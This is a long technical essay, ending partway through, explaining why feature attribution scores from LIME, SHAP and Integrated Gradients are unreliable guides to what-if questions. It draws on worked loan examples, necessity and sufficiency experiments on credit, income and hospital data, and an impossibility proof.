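# Local feature attributions as poor predictors of model behavior under changed inputs

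## What a feature attribution measures and what a what-if question asks

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of machine-learning models. Each method takes a model and one input, and scores every feature of that input, such as an applicant's income, a word in a review or a pixel, by how much it contributed to the output. Researchers call these scores local because they describe the model's behavior in a single case rather than its general behavior. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are among the best-known methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions uses of SHAP and Integrated Gradients in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts and cancer diagnosis.

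Readers of these scores often want to know how the model would respond to a changed input, which is slightly different from what the scores measure. For example, the scores alone cannot establish whether a higher income would get an applicant the loan, though she may well conclude that it would if she sees a large negative score next to "income". The reason is visible even in models small enough to work out by hand.

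Suppose a bank uses a model $f$ to score loan applications. The input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ lists the applicant's $d$ features, and the bank approves the loan if the score $f(x)$ reaches a decision threshold. A flip is a change in the decision, for example from denial to approval. A what-if question asks what the same model would output if certain features had different values, for example if the same applicant had two fewer late payments. Bilodeau and colleagues study such questions as "counterfactual model behaviour".

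A what-if question in this sense concerns only how the model's prediction would change if someone altered a feature. It leaves out other changes that may happen in practice, such as an applicant's credit score moving when she pays off a credit card, or the bank retraining its model before she reapplies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, defines attribution as the separate, narrow problem of splitting one prediction into per-feature contributions, which most methods compute relative to some reference distribution. The survey identifies confusing the two as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

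### How the methods arrive at a score

The simplest method is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives $\partial f / \partial x_i$ at the applicant's own values. Each derivative measures how fast the output rises or falls per unit of that feature, so we can use the gradient to answer a what-if question about a very small change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example where the gradient is a poor measure of credit. A one-feature model's output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the feature gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 without it. Zero is still the correct answer for someone who wants to know how the output would change at $x = 2.1$.

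LIME also stays near the input, but it looks at a wider neighborhood. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first redescribe the input as a row of on/off switches, such as whether a word is present or whether a patch of an image is visible or grayed out. LIME then switches off random subsets, runs the model on each of the resulting variants, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the outputs. Variants close to the original count for more in the fit. In symbols, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimizes

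$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $z$ is a variant, $z'$ its row of switches, $D$ a distance and $\sigma$ the width of the neighborhood. A cap on the number of features in $g$ keeps the explanation short, and the coefficients of $g$ are the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model bends sharply even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear summary to find. They suggest measuring how well $g$ fits the variants and showing the user that figure too.

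SHAP and Integrated Gradients need a further ingredient, the baseline: a reference input, or a set of them, against which the method measures each contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate it by how people assign blame. To blame something for an outcome is to compare the outcome with what would have happened in its absence, and a model needs some input to stand in for "absence". For an image that can be an all-black picture; for SHAP it is usually the training data, so that the comparison is with the average case. (LIME's grayed-out patches do a similar job, although Bilodeau and colleagues class LIME with the gradient, as a method that approximates the model around the input.)

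Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it jointly. The players here are the features. Start with the average output over the baseline, then fill in the applicant's actual values one feature at a time and note how far each one moves the expected output. In most models the size of each move depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The score of feature $i$ is

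$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the baseline. The bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Versions of SHAP differ in whether they let the features outside $S$ vary independently of those inside it. The version in the Python package that most people use does.

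Integrated Gradients walks instead. It moves along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, adds up the model's slopes on the way, and multiplies by the distance covered:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For the model whose output rises and then stays flat, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2, this gives the feature a score of 1, the whole difference in output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores always add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline. Completeness makes them attractive as explanations, and it is also one of the premises from which Bilodeau and colleagues prove their impossibility result.

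Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second 0, while the Shapley value gives each one half. They remark that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective, and neither set of scores predicts the answers to all the what-if questions. Raising the second feature above 3 changes nothing, as its Integrated Gradients score of 0 would suggest, but setting it to 0 lowers the output to 0. Raising the first feature from 1 to 2 doubles the output, which the equal Shapley scores would not suggest.

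### Explanations that come from running the model

Counterfactual explanations start from the what-if question. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model gives a different decision, ideally one as close to the original as possible. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling a rejected loan applicant, for example, that the bank denied the loan because their income was £30,000, and that with an income of £45,000 they would have received an offer. Several counterfactuals may help more than the closest one alone, since the closest may involve something the applicant cannot change.

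A counterfactual explanation of this kind is correct by construction, because someone has run the model on the changed input, but it is guaranteed only for that input. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old who learns that she needs 14,000 dollars in her account instead of 4,000 and plans to save for two years. If the model is irregular enough, the answer may no longer hold when she is 34 or if she saves more than 14,000 dollars, and she cannot tell from the counterfactual alone whether it will.

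An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how a model's output for one input changes as one feature varies across its range and the others stay fixed. It therefore answers a series of what-if questions about that input and feature. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues developed the method in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) because the usual plot at the time averaged such curves over everyone in the data, which can hide differences between cases. In one simulation, the outcome fell steeply with a feature for about half the cases and rose just as steeply for the other half. The averaged plot was nearly flat, but the individual curves showed one group rising and the other falling.

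*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) sorts the three outputs by what a reader can learn from each. A SHAP chart shows which features mattered most and whether each one helped or hurt. An ICE curve shows which way the score would move, and either a counterfactual or an ICE curve shows what to change.

### Two faults, two models, one explanation

SHAP also averages, though over orderings of the features rather than over people, and it can lose just as much information. Suppose a bank checks loan applications for two faults, a past default and an unverified income, and could use either of two models that output 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval. The both-faults model denies the loan only if both faults are present, while the either-fault model denies it if at least one is. Both models approve the baseline applicant, who has no faults, and deny the applicant in question,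 who has both.

With two features there are only two orders in which to add the faults, so the Shapley calculation is short.

| | Both-faults model | Either-fault model |
|---|---|---|
| Default added first, then income | default 0, income 1 | default 1, income 0 |
| Income added first, then default | default 1, income 0 | default 0, income 1 |
| Shapley values (average of the two rows) | default 0.5, income 0.5 | default 0.5, income 0.5 |
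| Output if she removes one fault | 0, approval | 1, still a denial |

Under the both-faults model, the fault added second changes the decision and gets all the credit, whereas under the either-fault model the fault added first does. Averaging over the two orders removes this difference, so the applicant receives the same explanation from both banks. But if she verifies her income, only one of them approves her.

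The table also shows how the Shapley average obscures the answer to her question. Removing one fault from this applicant while the other remains reverses the step in which that fault was added last. That step is worth 1 under the both-faults model and 0 under the either-fault model. It is the only term in the average that bears on her question, but the average combines it with the effect of adding the fault to an applicant who has no other. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make the general point that the effect of changing one input is only one of the quantities that go into its Shapley value.

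Integrated Gradients also fails to distinguish the two models. Let each fault be a number between 0 and 1, and write the both-faults model as $ab$ and the either-fault model as $a + b - ab$. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope in $a$ averages one half for both models. The plain gradient at (1, 1), which uses no baseline, does distinguish them, with slopes of 1 and 1 for the both-faults model and 0 and 0 for the either-fault model. LIME's result depends on how it weights the variants. If it weights all four combinations of faults equally, it gives the same values of one half as SHAP. The more weight it puts on variants with just one fault removed, relative to the variant with both removed, the closer its values come to the gradient's.

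ICE curves would also have distinguished the two banks, dropping to 0 under the both-faults model and staying flat under the either-fault model. The applicant can get the loan from either bank by removing both faults, even though both of her curves are flat under the either-fault model. ICE curves cannot show this because they vary one feature at a time.

Attributions can also be a poor guide to the effect of a change when features take numeric values rather than being simply present or absent. Kumar and colleagues show that if a model multiplies together independent features that average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, however different their values. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5. Adding 0.1 to the smaller input doubles the output to 2, while adding 0.1 to the larger one raises it only to 1.01. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a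 milder example, the model $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, where each feature averages 0 but equals 1 for the input being explained. Each feature scores 1, yet a small change to $x_2$ or $x_3$ moves the output twice as far as the same change to $x_1$.

### When the feature that matters scores zero

One might suspect that interactions cause all the trouble, since in each of these cases the effect of one feature depends on another. A linear model has no interactions, and Lundberg and Lee give a simple formula for it: if $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ and the features are independent, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

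$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i]),$$

the feature's weight times its distance from the average. (Integrated Gradients gives the same result if the average applicant is its baseline.) Here is a loan model of that kind. The bank approves at a score of 0 or above, and the average applicant scores 1. The model takes off 4 points for each late payment, and the average applicant has three of them. This applicant also has three. Her credit history and her income are both below average, and her score is 1 − 7 + 0 − 2 = −8, a denial.

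| Feature | SHAP value | Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | −7 | up to the average | −1 | denial |
| Income | −2 | up to the average | −6 | denial |
| Late payments | 0 | from three to one | 0 | approval |

Two fewer late payments would get the applicant the loan, while an average credit history would still leave her one point short. Yet anyone reading only the SHAP values would tell her to work on her credit history and ignore the late payments.

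The scores here are correct, and in a linear model a SHAP value gives the exact effect of one change, which is setting the feature to its average. Setting this applicant's credit history to the average would raise the total by 7. But the SHAP value is the slope multiplied by the distance from the baseline, and predicting the effect of any other change requires the slope alone. A score of −7 could come from a steep slope and a small shortfall or from a gentle slope and a large one. A reader who also knew the applicant's value and the average could recover the slope by dividing the score by the difference between them. This doesn't work for late payments, because the difference is zero and any slope would produce the same score.

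If the baseline were someone with one late payment, the same applicant's three late payments would contribute −4 × (3 − 1) = −8, the largest score on the list, even though the model and the applicant are unchanged.

When the model is nonlinear, the sign of a score also becomes unreliable. Kumar and colleagues use a one-feature model, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where the feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. Someone at $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, so the feature's SHAP value is +2. But the function peaks at $x = 1$, so any change to $x$ lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues warn that a positive score does not in general mean that raising the feature raises the output, and that a score of zero does not mean that the model ignores the feature.

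Analysts often plot a feature's SHAP value against the feature itself for many people, but the plot is certain to match the model's response to that feature only if the model is additive, meaning a sum of separate functions of one feature each. For the curve above, such a plot would reveal the peak because the model has only one feature. Günther and colleagues give a counterexample from a model that predicts heart disease. Among patients similar to one particular patient, the SHAP value for age rises with age, and a doctor would naturally infer that the predicted risk does too. When the researchers varied only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age rose. The plot shows only age's own share of the prediction, while a change in age can also change the shares of other features, such as chest pain during exercise. Günther and colleagues consider additivity unrealistic for most models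 in practice, though some are close to additive within a small region around a given patient.

### Necessity, sufficiency and simulation

The examples so far rely on looking inside the model. For models too large for that, researchers use a few measurable properties, including necessity and sufficiency. A feature's value is necessary for a decision to the extent that changing it, with the other features held fixed, can flip the decision. It is sufficient to the extent that holding it fixed preserves the decision while the other features change. Each fault is necessary but not sufficient for the denial under the both-faults model, and sufficient but not necessary under the either-fault model. These properties therefore distinguish the two models, while the Shapley values, which were 0.5 for each fault in both models, do not.

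The terms "necessity" and "sufficiency" have a long history in philosophy. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that formulations which are equivalent in logic may no longer be equivalent once probabilities are involved. The definitions above follow *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020), which treats both as matters of degree, measured by the share of possible changes that flip the decision or leave it unchanged. In one example, a model outputs "yes" if $0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3$ is at least 0.5. With all three features at 1, the sum is 0.6. Setting $x_1$ to 0 flips the answer, but setting $x_2$ or $x_3$ to 0 does not, so only $x_1$ is necessary. It is not sufficient, because on its own it contributes only 0.4. Mothilal and Tan also measured both properties for the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest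 on real credit and income data, and these features often had neither.

Simulatability measures how well a reader can predict a model's outputs. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measure an explanation's usefulness by how much seeing it improves the accuracy of those predictions. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's output on a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output on a changed version of that input. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) ran both tests on people, before and after they had seen explanations. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give both kinds of task to two language models, along with prose accounts of SHAP values that the same two models wrote.

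Counterfactual simulation is the only one of the two tests that uses a what-if question. In the case of the applicant with two faults, the reader would see her file, the denial and the two scores of 0.5, and would have to predict the decision after she verifies her income. A reader who does not know which of the two models the bank uses, and has no reason to think either is more likely, can do no better than chance.

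## Changing the top-ranked features: tests on credit, income and hospital data

Testing whether the highest-scoring feature would flip a trained model's decision requires changing the feature and running the model again, unless the model is small enough to work out by hand. Mothilal, Tan, Divyat Mahajan and Amit Sharma ran this test on models that predict income, loan repayment, credit risk and hospital admission. In the credit-risk data, they usually found no way to flip a prediction by changing only the feature that LIME or SHAP ranked first.

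### Counting the flips

Trying every possible change to a feature takes too long in practice, so Mothilal and Tan measured necessity and sufficiency with counterfactual generators, programs that search for changed inputs for which the model's decision is different. A generator can normally change any feature. To measure a feature's necessity, they let the generator change only that feature. To measure its sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and let the generator change all the others.

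Suppose they request $n$ counterfactuals for each of $N$ inputs. Let $C_j$ be the number of distinct, successful counterfactuals that the generator finds when only feature $j$ may change, $C_{-j}$ the number when everything except $j$ may change, and $C_{\text{all}}$ the number when there are no restrictions. Then

$$\text{Necessity}_j = \frac{C_j}{nN}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency}_j = \frac{C_{\text{all}} - C_{-j}}{nN}.$$

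For example, if four counterfactuals are requested for each of 200 inputs, the generator can return at most 800. If it finds 240 by changing only one feature, that feature's necessity is 30%. If it finds 800 with no restrictions and 760 with the feature held fixed, the feature's sufficiency is 5%. The sufficiency formula subtracts from $C_{\text{all}}$ because generators sometimes fail even when every feature can change, and those failures aren't evidence that the fixed feature kept the decision from changing.

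Mothilal and Tan used two generators. The method of Wachter and colleagues looks for an input $c$ that minimizes

$$\text{loss}\bigl(f(c), y'\bigr) + \lambda\,\text{dist}(c, x),$$

where $y'$ is the desired decision and $x$ the original input. It finds one counterfactual per run, so they ran it repeatedly from random starting points, which can produce duplicates. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which three of the four researchers had developed earlier, looks for a whole set at once and has an extra term that rewards the counterfactuals for differing from one another.

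| Dataset | Features | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Adult-Income | 8 | whether a person in the 1994 US census earns over $50,000 |
| LendingClub | 8 | whether a borrower repays a loan |
| German-Credit | 20 | whether a borrower is a good or bad credit risk |
| HospitalTriage | 222 | whether an emergency patient will be admitted |

They trained the models in PyTorch, a library for neural networks. The hospital model, which they reproduced from an earlier study, has two hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. From each dataset they drew 200 random test inputs, ranked each input's features with LIME and SHAP, and ran the generators on the features ranked first, second and third.

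### Two features that can each flip the output

A small example shows what they expected to find. The model outputs 1 when $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2$ is at least 0.5, and both features range from 0 to 1. At the input (1, 1), the sum is 0.55, only 0.05 above the threshold. Lowering $x_1$ to 0.88 flips the output to 0, and so does lowering $x_2$ to 0.49. The first five rows of the table give the scores Mothilal and Tan report, and the last row follows from the formula.

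| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, training data as baseline | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| SHAP, median input as baseline | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Share of DiCE counterfactuals that change the feature | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Share of Wachter counterfactuals that change the feature | 1.0 | 0.975 |
| Share of the feature's range that flips the output by itself | 0.89 | 0.50 |

LIME and SHAP both scored $x_1$ much higher than the other feature, while the counterfactual generators changed the two about equally often. Mothilal and Tan propose this frequency as an importance score, but it does not measure the effect of changing one feature alone. DiCE changed each feature so often that at least 94% of its counterfactuals must have changed both, although changing either one would have been enough to change the prediction.

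The SHAP scores in the second row are easy to check. Over the training data, the output averages about 0.03, because few pairs of values reach the threshold. With $x_1$ fixed at 1, the output is 1 half the time, and with $x_2$ fixed at 1 it is 1 about a ninth of the time. The score for $x_2$ is the average of two increases in the expected output, from 0.03 to 0.11 when $x_2$ is added first and from 0.50 to 1 when it is added last. That average is 0.29, which differs from the reported 0.28 because of sampling. The second increase, 0.50, is also the share of $x_2$'s range that flips the output, which is the answer to the what-if question. As in the two-fault loan example, the score is lower than this answer because it also averages in the other increase.

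The third row shows how much SHAP scores can depend on the baseline, which here is the median input, (0.5, 0.5). Lowering $x_2$ from 1 to 0.5 brings the sum to exactly 0.5, for which the model still outputs 1, so SHAP gives $x_2$ a score of 0. If the median had been 0.49, both features would have scored 0.5. Mothilal and Tan used a median baseline for SHAP in their main experiments because a larger one made the program slow, and they acknowledge that this may limit SHAP's performance.

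### What the top-ranked features could do alone

In German-Credit, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Adult-Income showed the same pattern less strongly. When the generators could instead change all the features outside the top three, they succeeded almost every time in German-Credit. This comparison favors the lower-ranked features, because 17 of them can change together while each top-ranked feature is changed alone. It still shows that someone could usually flip the decision without changing any of the top three features.

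LendingClub was different because one feature dominates it. The company gives each loan one of seven grades to indicate how likely the borrower is to repay. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. When Mothilal and Tan requested a single counterfactual, changing LIME's top feature alone almost always produced one. Necessity fell as they requested more, and when they requested more than four, DiCE had more success changing the features outside the top three.

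This fall is partly due to counting only distinct counterfactuals. A grade with seven levels has six other values, so changing it alone can yield at most six of the eight counterfactuals requested. Changing a yes/no feature alone can yield at most one, even if the change flips the decision every time. The results for a single counterfactual are therefore the best guide to whether a feature can flip a decision.

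The order of the features was more reliable than one might expect from these low percentages. In the three smaller datasets, necessity fell from the first-ranked feature to the third, except for LIME's second-ranked feature in Adult-Income, which was usually education level. Someone who could try only one of the top three features would generally do best to try the first, but in German-Credit would still fail more often than not.

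The generators found more counterfactuals when the top features could change together. But even with all three free to change, they could not find every counterfactual when Mothilal and Tan requested more than one per input. The shortfall was largest in German-Credit, where the top three are a small share of the features.

Fixing the top features also did little to prevent a decision from changing. In Adult-Income and German-Credit, the generators found nearly all the requested counterfactuals with any one of the top three features fixed, so sufficiency was close to zero. Fixing several of them at once gave similar results. In LendingClub, fixing the top feature raised sufficiency when DiCE had to find more than one counterfactual, but it stayed below 20%. The Wachter method gave higher sufficiency on this dataset, which Mothilal and Tan attribute to its difficulty in finding several distinct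 counterfactuals.

*GradCFA* (2026), which presents a method for producing counterfactuals and attributions together, reports a case where the top features did matter for changing the decision. On fetal health data, the method could not find successful counterfactuals when either of the two highest-scoring features was held fixed. The scores came from the method itself, although SHAP ranked the same feature first. The top two scores were much higher than in the other datasets tested, so the case resembles LendingClub, where one feature dominates. Attributions seem to predict flips better when a model relies heavily on one or two features.

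### Larger numbers of features

The hospital data has 13 features recorded at triage, 9 demographic features and 200 yes/no features for patients' complaints. SHAP again ranked features in order of necessity, but LIME did not. Changing the feature that LIME ranked third produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing the first or the second. For about 26% of patients, LIME's third-ranked feature was the Emergency Severity Index, the triage nurse's rating of urgency. DiCE's counterfactuals changed the index often enough to place it in the top ten for more than 60% of patients.

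Holding any one of the top three features fixed made no difference to the number of counterfactuals DiCE could find. LIME's and SHAP's scores also had almost no correlation with each other. Mothilal and Tan point out that the choice of method could change a judgment about fairness. DiCE's counterfactuals showed that changes to demographic details could alter a prediction, but someone who saw only LIME's scores might think the model fair, because complaints contributed more to its predictions on average than demographic details did.

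Mothilal and Tan conclude that top-ranked features become less necessary and less sufficient as the number of features grows. This is plausible, since a single feature will often account for less of the output when there are many. But four datasets are weak evidence for a trend, and the two with eight features gave very different results.

Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, provide some further support. They thought testing only the top three features was too narrow, so they compared entire feature rankings with rankings by necessity on three medical datasets. They measured agreement with the Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

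| Dataset | Features | LIME and necessity | SHAP and necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 7 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Cervical cancer | 24 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.16 means that the two rankings agree on the order of 58% of pairs of features, compared with 50% by chance. These figures are averages over several ways of choosing the inputs that LIME and SHAP compare with the case being explained. SHAP's correlation on the diabetes data rose to 0.80 when Pawar and colleagues restricted the comparison to inputs with the opposite prediction.

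### Whether the top features suffice together

A group of top-ranked features might determine a prediction even if none of them does so alone. David Watson and colleagues tested this in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*. They took other inputs from the data, copied in the original input's values for a chosen set of features, and measured how often the model then gave the original prediction. This proportion is the set's probability of sufficiency.

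They calculated it for SHAP's top $k$ features, with $k$ from one to nine, and for the best set of the same size that their own method, LENS, found. LENS did better at every size, both for 50 inputs from the German credit data and for 25 emails from SpamAssassin, a public collection used to train spam filters. LENS had a built-in advantage because it searches for the sets with the highest probability of sufficiency. The experiment therefore shows that SHAP's top $k$ features are often not the best $k$ to hold fixed, but it doesn't show that they fail to support the prediction.

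Watson and colleagues also prove that, for a yes/no decision, the quantity $v(S)$ in the SHAP formula is the probability of sufficiency of the set $S$, which helps explain the gap. A SHAP value is thus the average amount by which a feature raises the sufficiency of the sets it joins. But a feature with a high average may add no sufficiency when it joins the features ranked next to it.

Suppose a bank denies a loan if the application has at least one of two credit faults and at least one of three paperwork faults. An applicant has all five, and the baseline applicant has none. Each credit fault gets a SHAP value of 0.3 and each paperwork fault about 0.13. The two credit faults therefore rank highest, but they would not lead to a denial without a paperwork fault, whereas one fault of each kind would.

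*A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test on models that predict whether drilling at a site will find oil or gas. An earlier presentation of the work, *A Counterfactual Analysis of Interpretations in High Dimensional DHI Data* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2023), describes 350 sites with 33 features each. The researchers thought DiCE too slow and unreliable for sparse data with many features, so they changed feature values directly instead of using a counterfactual generator like it. To measure necessity, they varied one feature of a site in small steps and counted how many of the variants changed the prediction. To measure sufficiency, they copied a feature's value from one site into sites with the opposite prediction and counted how many of those predictions switched.

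The tests covered four models: logistic regression, naive Bayes, a random forest, and a weighted vote of these three. For naive Bayes and the weighted vote, the second-ranked features were on average more necessary than the first-ranked ones, under both LIME and SHAP. These two models' results are hardly independent, since naive Bayes has five of the seven votes. For the random forest, both methods' rankings matched necessity well. SHAP's rankings also matched sufficiency fairly well for all four models.

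The reversal is limited evidence about individual predictions, because Chowdhury and colleagues calculated each feature's necessity over the whole dataset and then averaged these figures for the features that held each rank. With naive Bayes, one feature came first in 71 of 101 SHAP explanations and another came second in 50, so the reversal probably depends heavily on the overall necessity of these two features. It does not establish that the second-ranked feature was the better one to change at any particular site.

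### Whether a feature that cannot flip the decision deserves a high score

A defender of SHAP could accept these measurements and still argue that the scores are correct. In the linear loan model of the previous section, the applicant's credit history had the largest score, and that score was correct, even though raising her credit history to the average would not have flipped the decision. Whether a large contribution can flip a decision depends on how far the output is from the threshold, and the experiments average over inputs at many distances from it.

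A feature can be neither necessary nor sufficient and still deserve credit. Suppose a bank denies any application with at least two of three faults, and an applicant has all three. No single fault is necessary, because removing one leaves two and the application is still denied. None is sufficient either, because an application with only one fault is approved. Together, the faults are the whole reason for the denial, so SHAP reasonably gives each a third of the credit. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, also argue that explanations based on only one of the two properties can be incomplete.

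Low necessity shows that a high score is weak evidence that changing the feature will flip the decision, but it does not show that LIME or SHAP miscalculated. The methods are harder to defend when a lower-ranked feature did better than a higher-ranked one, as with the urgency rating in the hospital data. Someone who used LIME to choose which feature to change in such a case would have started with the wrong one.

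In some cases, the score is hard to justify even as a measure of contribution. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes models for which SHAP gives importance to irrelevant features, or ranks them above relevant ones. A feature is irrelevant here if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction.

### How much depends on the search

Mothilal and Tan define necessity and sufficiency in terms of shares of possible changes, but their generators search for changes that flip the output, which greatly affects sufficiency. In their two-feature example, the output remains 1 half the time when $x_1$ stays at 1 and $x_2$ varies at random, but only a ninth of the time when $x_2$ stays at 1 and $x_1$ varies. By this measure $x_1$ is much more sufficient than $x_2$, consistent with its higher SHAP score. A good generator, however, will find a flip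 in both cases, so both features will have a sufficiency of zero.

This may be why the drilling study found that SHAP's rankings matched sufficiency, while Mothilal and Tan found almost no sufficiency. With 19 features free to change in German-Credit, a generator has to find only one combination of changes that reverses the decision. A near-zero result means that such a combination nearly always exists, even if most combinations would not change the decision.

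The results also depend on the generator. For 98% of inputs in German-Credit, the two features that DiCE changed most often were those LIME ranked 13th and 18th. The Wachter method most often changed the feature that LIME ranked 16th. The two generators agreed with each other less than the Wachter method agreed with LIME and SHAP. Mothilal and Tan found that DiCE's results barely changed when they adjusted the weight it gives to diversity, but that test does not address the differences between generators.

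DiCE also tends to change more features than necessary. For a 42-year-old government employee in the Adult-Income data, Watson and colleagues report that each of DiCE's five suggestions changed at least two features, and four of them changed four or more. Using LENS, they found that changing either education or marital status was enough to flip the prediction. A feature's frequency in DiCE's counterfactuals is therefore a poor measure of whether the flip depended on it.

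Whether a feature counts as necessary can depend entirely on how far it is allowed to move. In the two-feature example, $x_1$ has to fall by more than 0.11 to flip the output, and $x_2$ by more than 0.5. If neither may move by more than 0.1, neither is necessary. With a limit of 0.2, only $x_1$ is necessary, and with a limit of 0.6, both are. Mothilal and Tan suggest a bounded region around the original value for numeric features, but setting any such bound requires judging which changes are reasonable.

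They also let each feature change independently of the others, which Watson and colleagues criticize as a strong assumption. A LendingClub grade, for instance, partly reflects the borrower's credit score, so a counterfactual that changes only the grade may describe a loan that would never exist. It is still legitimate to ask what the model would output for that loan, but a flip that occurs only for unrealistic inputs is of little use to a borrower.

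Most of these difficulties disappear when someone asks about a specific change to one feature. The question sets the range, and a single run of the model gives the answer without a generator. An ICE curve shows whether any other value of that feature would flip the decision.

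## A proof that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing

Mothilal and Tan tested attributions by changing the top-ranked features. In a 2024 *PNAS* paper, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no other rule for reading the scores, such as trusting only very large ones or considering the whole list together, can work in general. For a broad class of models, anyone who sees only SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores has no guarantee of beating chance at inferring how the model responds to changes near the input.

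The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness, as before, means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity concerns additive models, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. A method is linear if each feature's score in such a model is the score it would get in the one-feature model $f_j$ alone. With only one feature, completeness leaves only one possible score, so the two properties together give

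$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathrm{E}[f_j(X_j)],$$

where $X$ is a random draw from the baseline. All complete and linear methods therefore agree on additive models, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients can differ only where features interact.

This formula gives the amount by which the output would fall, on average, if someone replaced the feature's value with one drawn at random from the baseline. People rarely want to know that. An applicant wants to know the effect of a particular change, often a small one, but the average also depends on how the model behaves on inputs far from hers.

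### Three models with the same score

This example uses models with a single feature, an input of 0, and a baseline distributed uniformly between −2 and 2. We want to know how the output changes if the feature moves by up to 1 in either direction. The table gives the outputs of three models at five points, and each model is linear between neighboring points.

| Feature value | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
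|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Falling model | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Flat model | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Between −1 and 1, the first model's output rises with the feature, the second's falls, and the third's does not change. But all three output 0 at the input and average −0.5 over the baseline, so the feature's score is 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 in each case. Nobody could tell from this score which model produced it, even if they also knew the output and the baseline average, because the models share those too.

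The score of 0.5 comes from the −2 at both ends. If we replace −2 with $e$, the baseline average becomes $e/4$ and the score becomes $-e/4$, whatever the model does in the middle. Ends of 4 give all three models a score of −1, and ends of 0 give all three a score of 0, including the two whose output clearly depends on the feature near the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behavior in a neighborhood of the input, then change the model outside that neighborhood until the baseline average, and with it the attribution, takes any value they choose. The attribution can therefore be the same for two models that behave in opposite ways near the input, or very different for two models that are identical there. The argument extends to many features because, in an additive model, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function, so they can adjust the scores one at a time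 to match any given list.

The construction needs two assumptions. The first is that the baseline extends outside the neighborhood in question, since otherwise changing the model there would not change the score. This is usually true when the baseline is the training data and the question is about a small change. When Integrated Gradients uses a single reference input, such as a black image, that input must lie outside the neighborhood.

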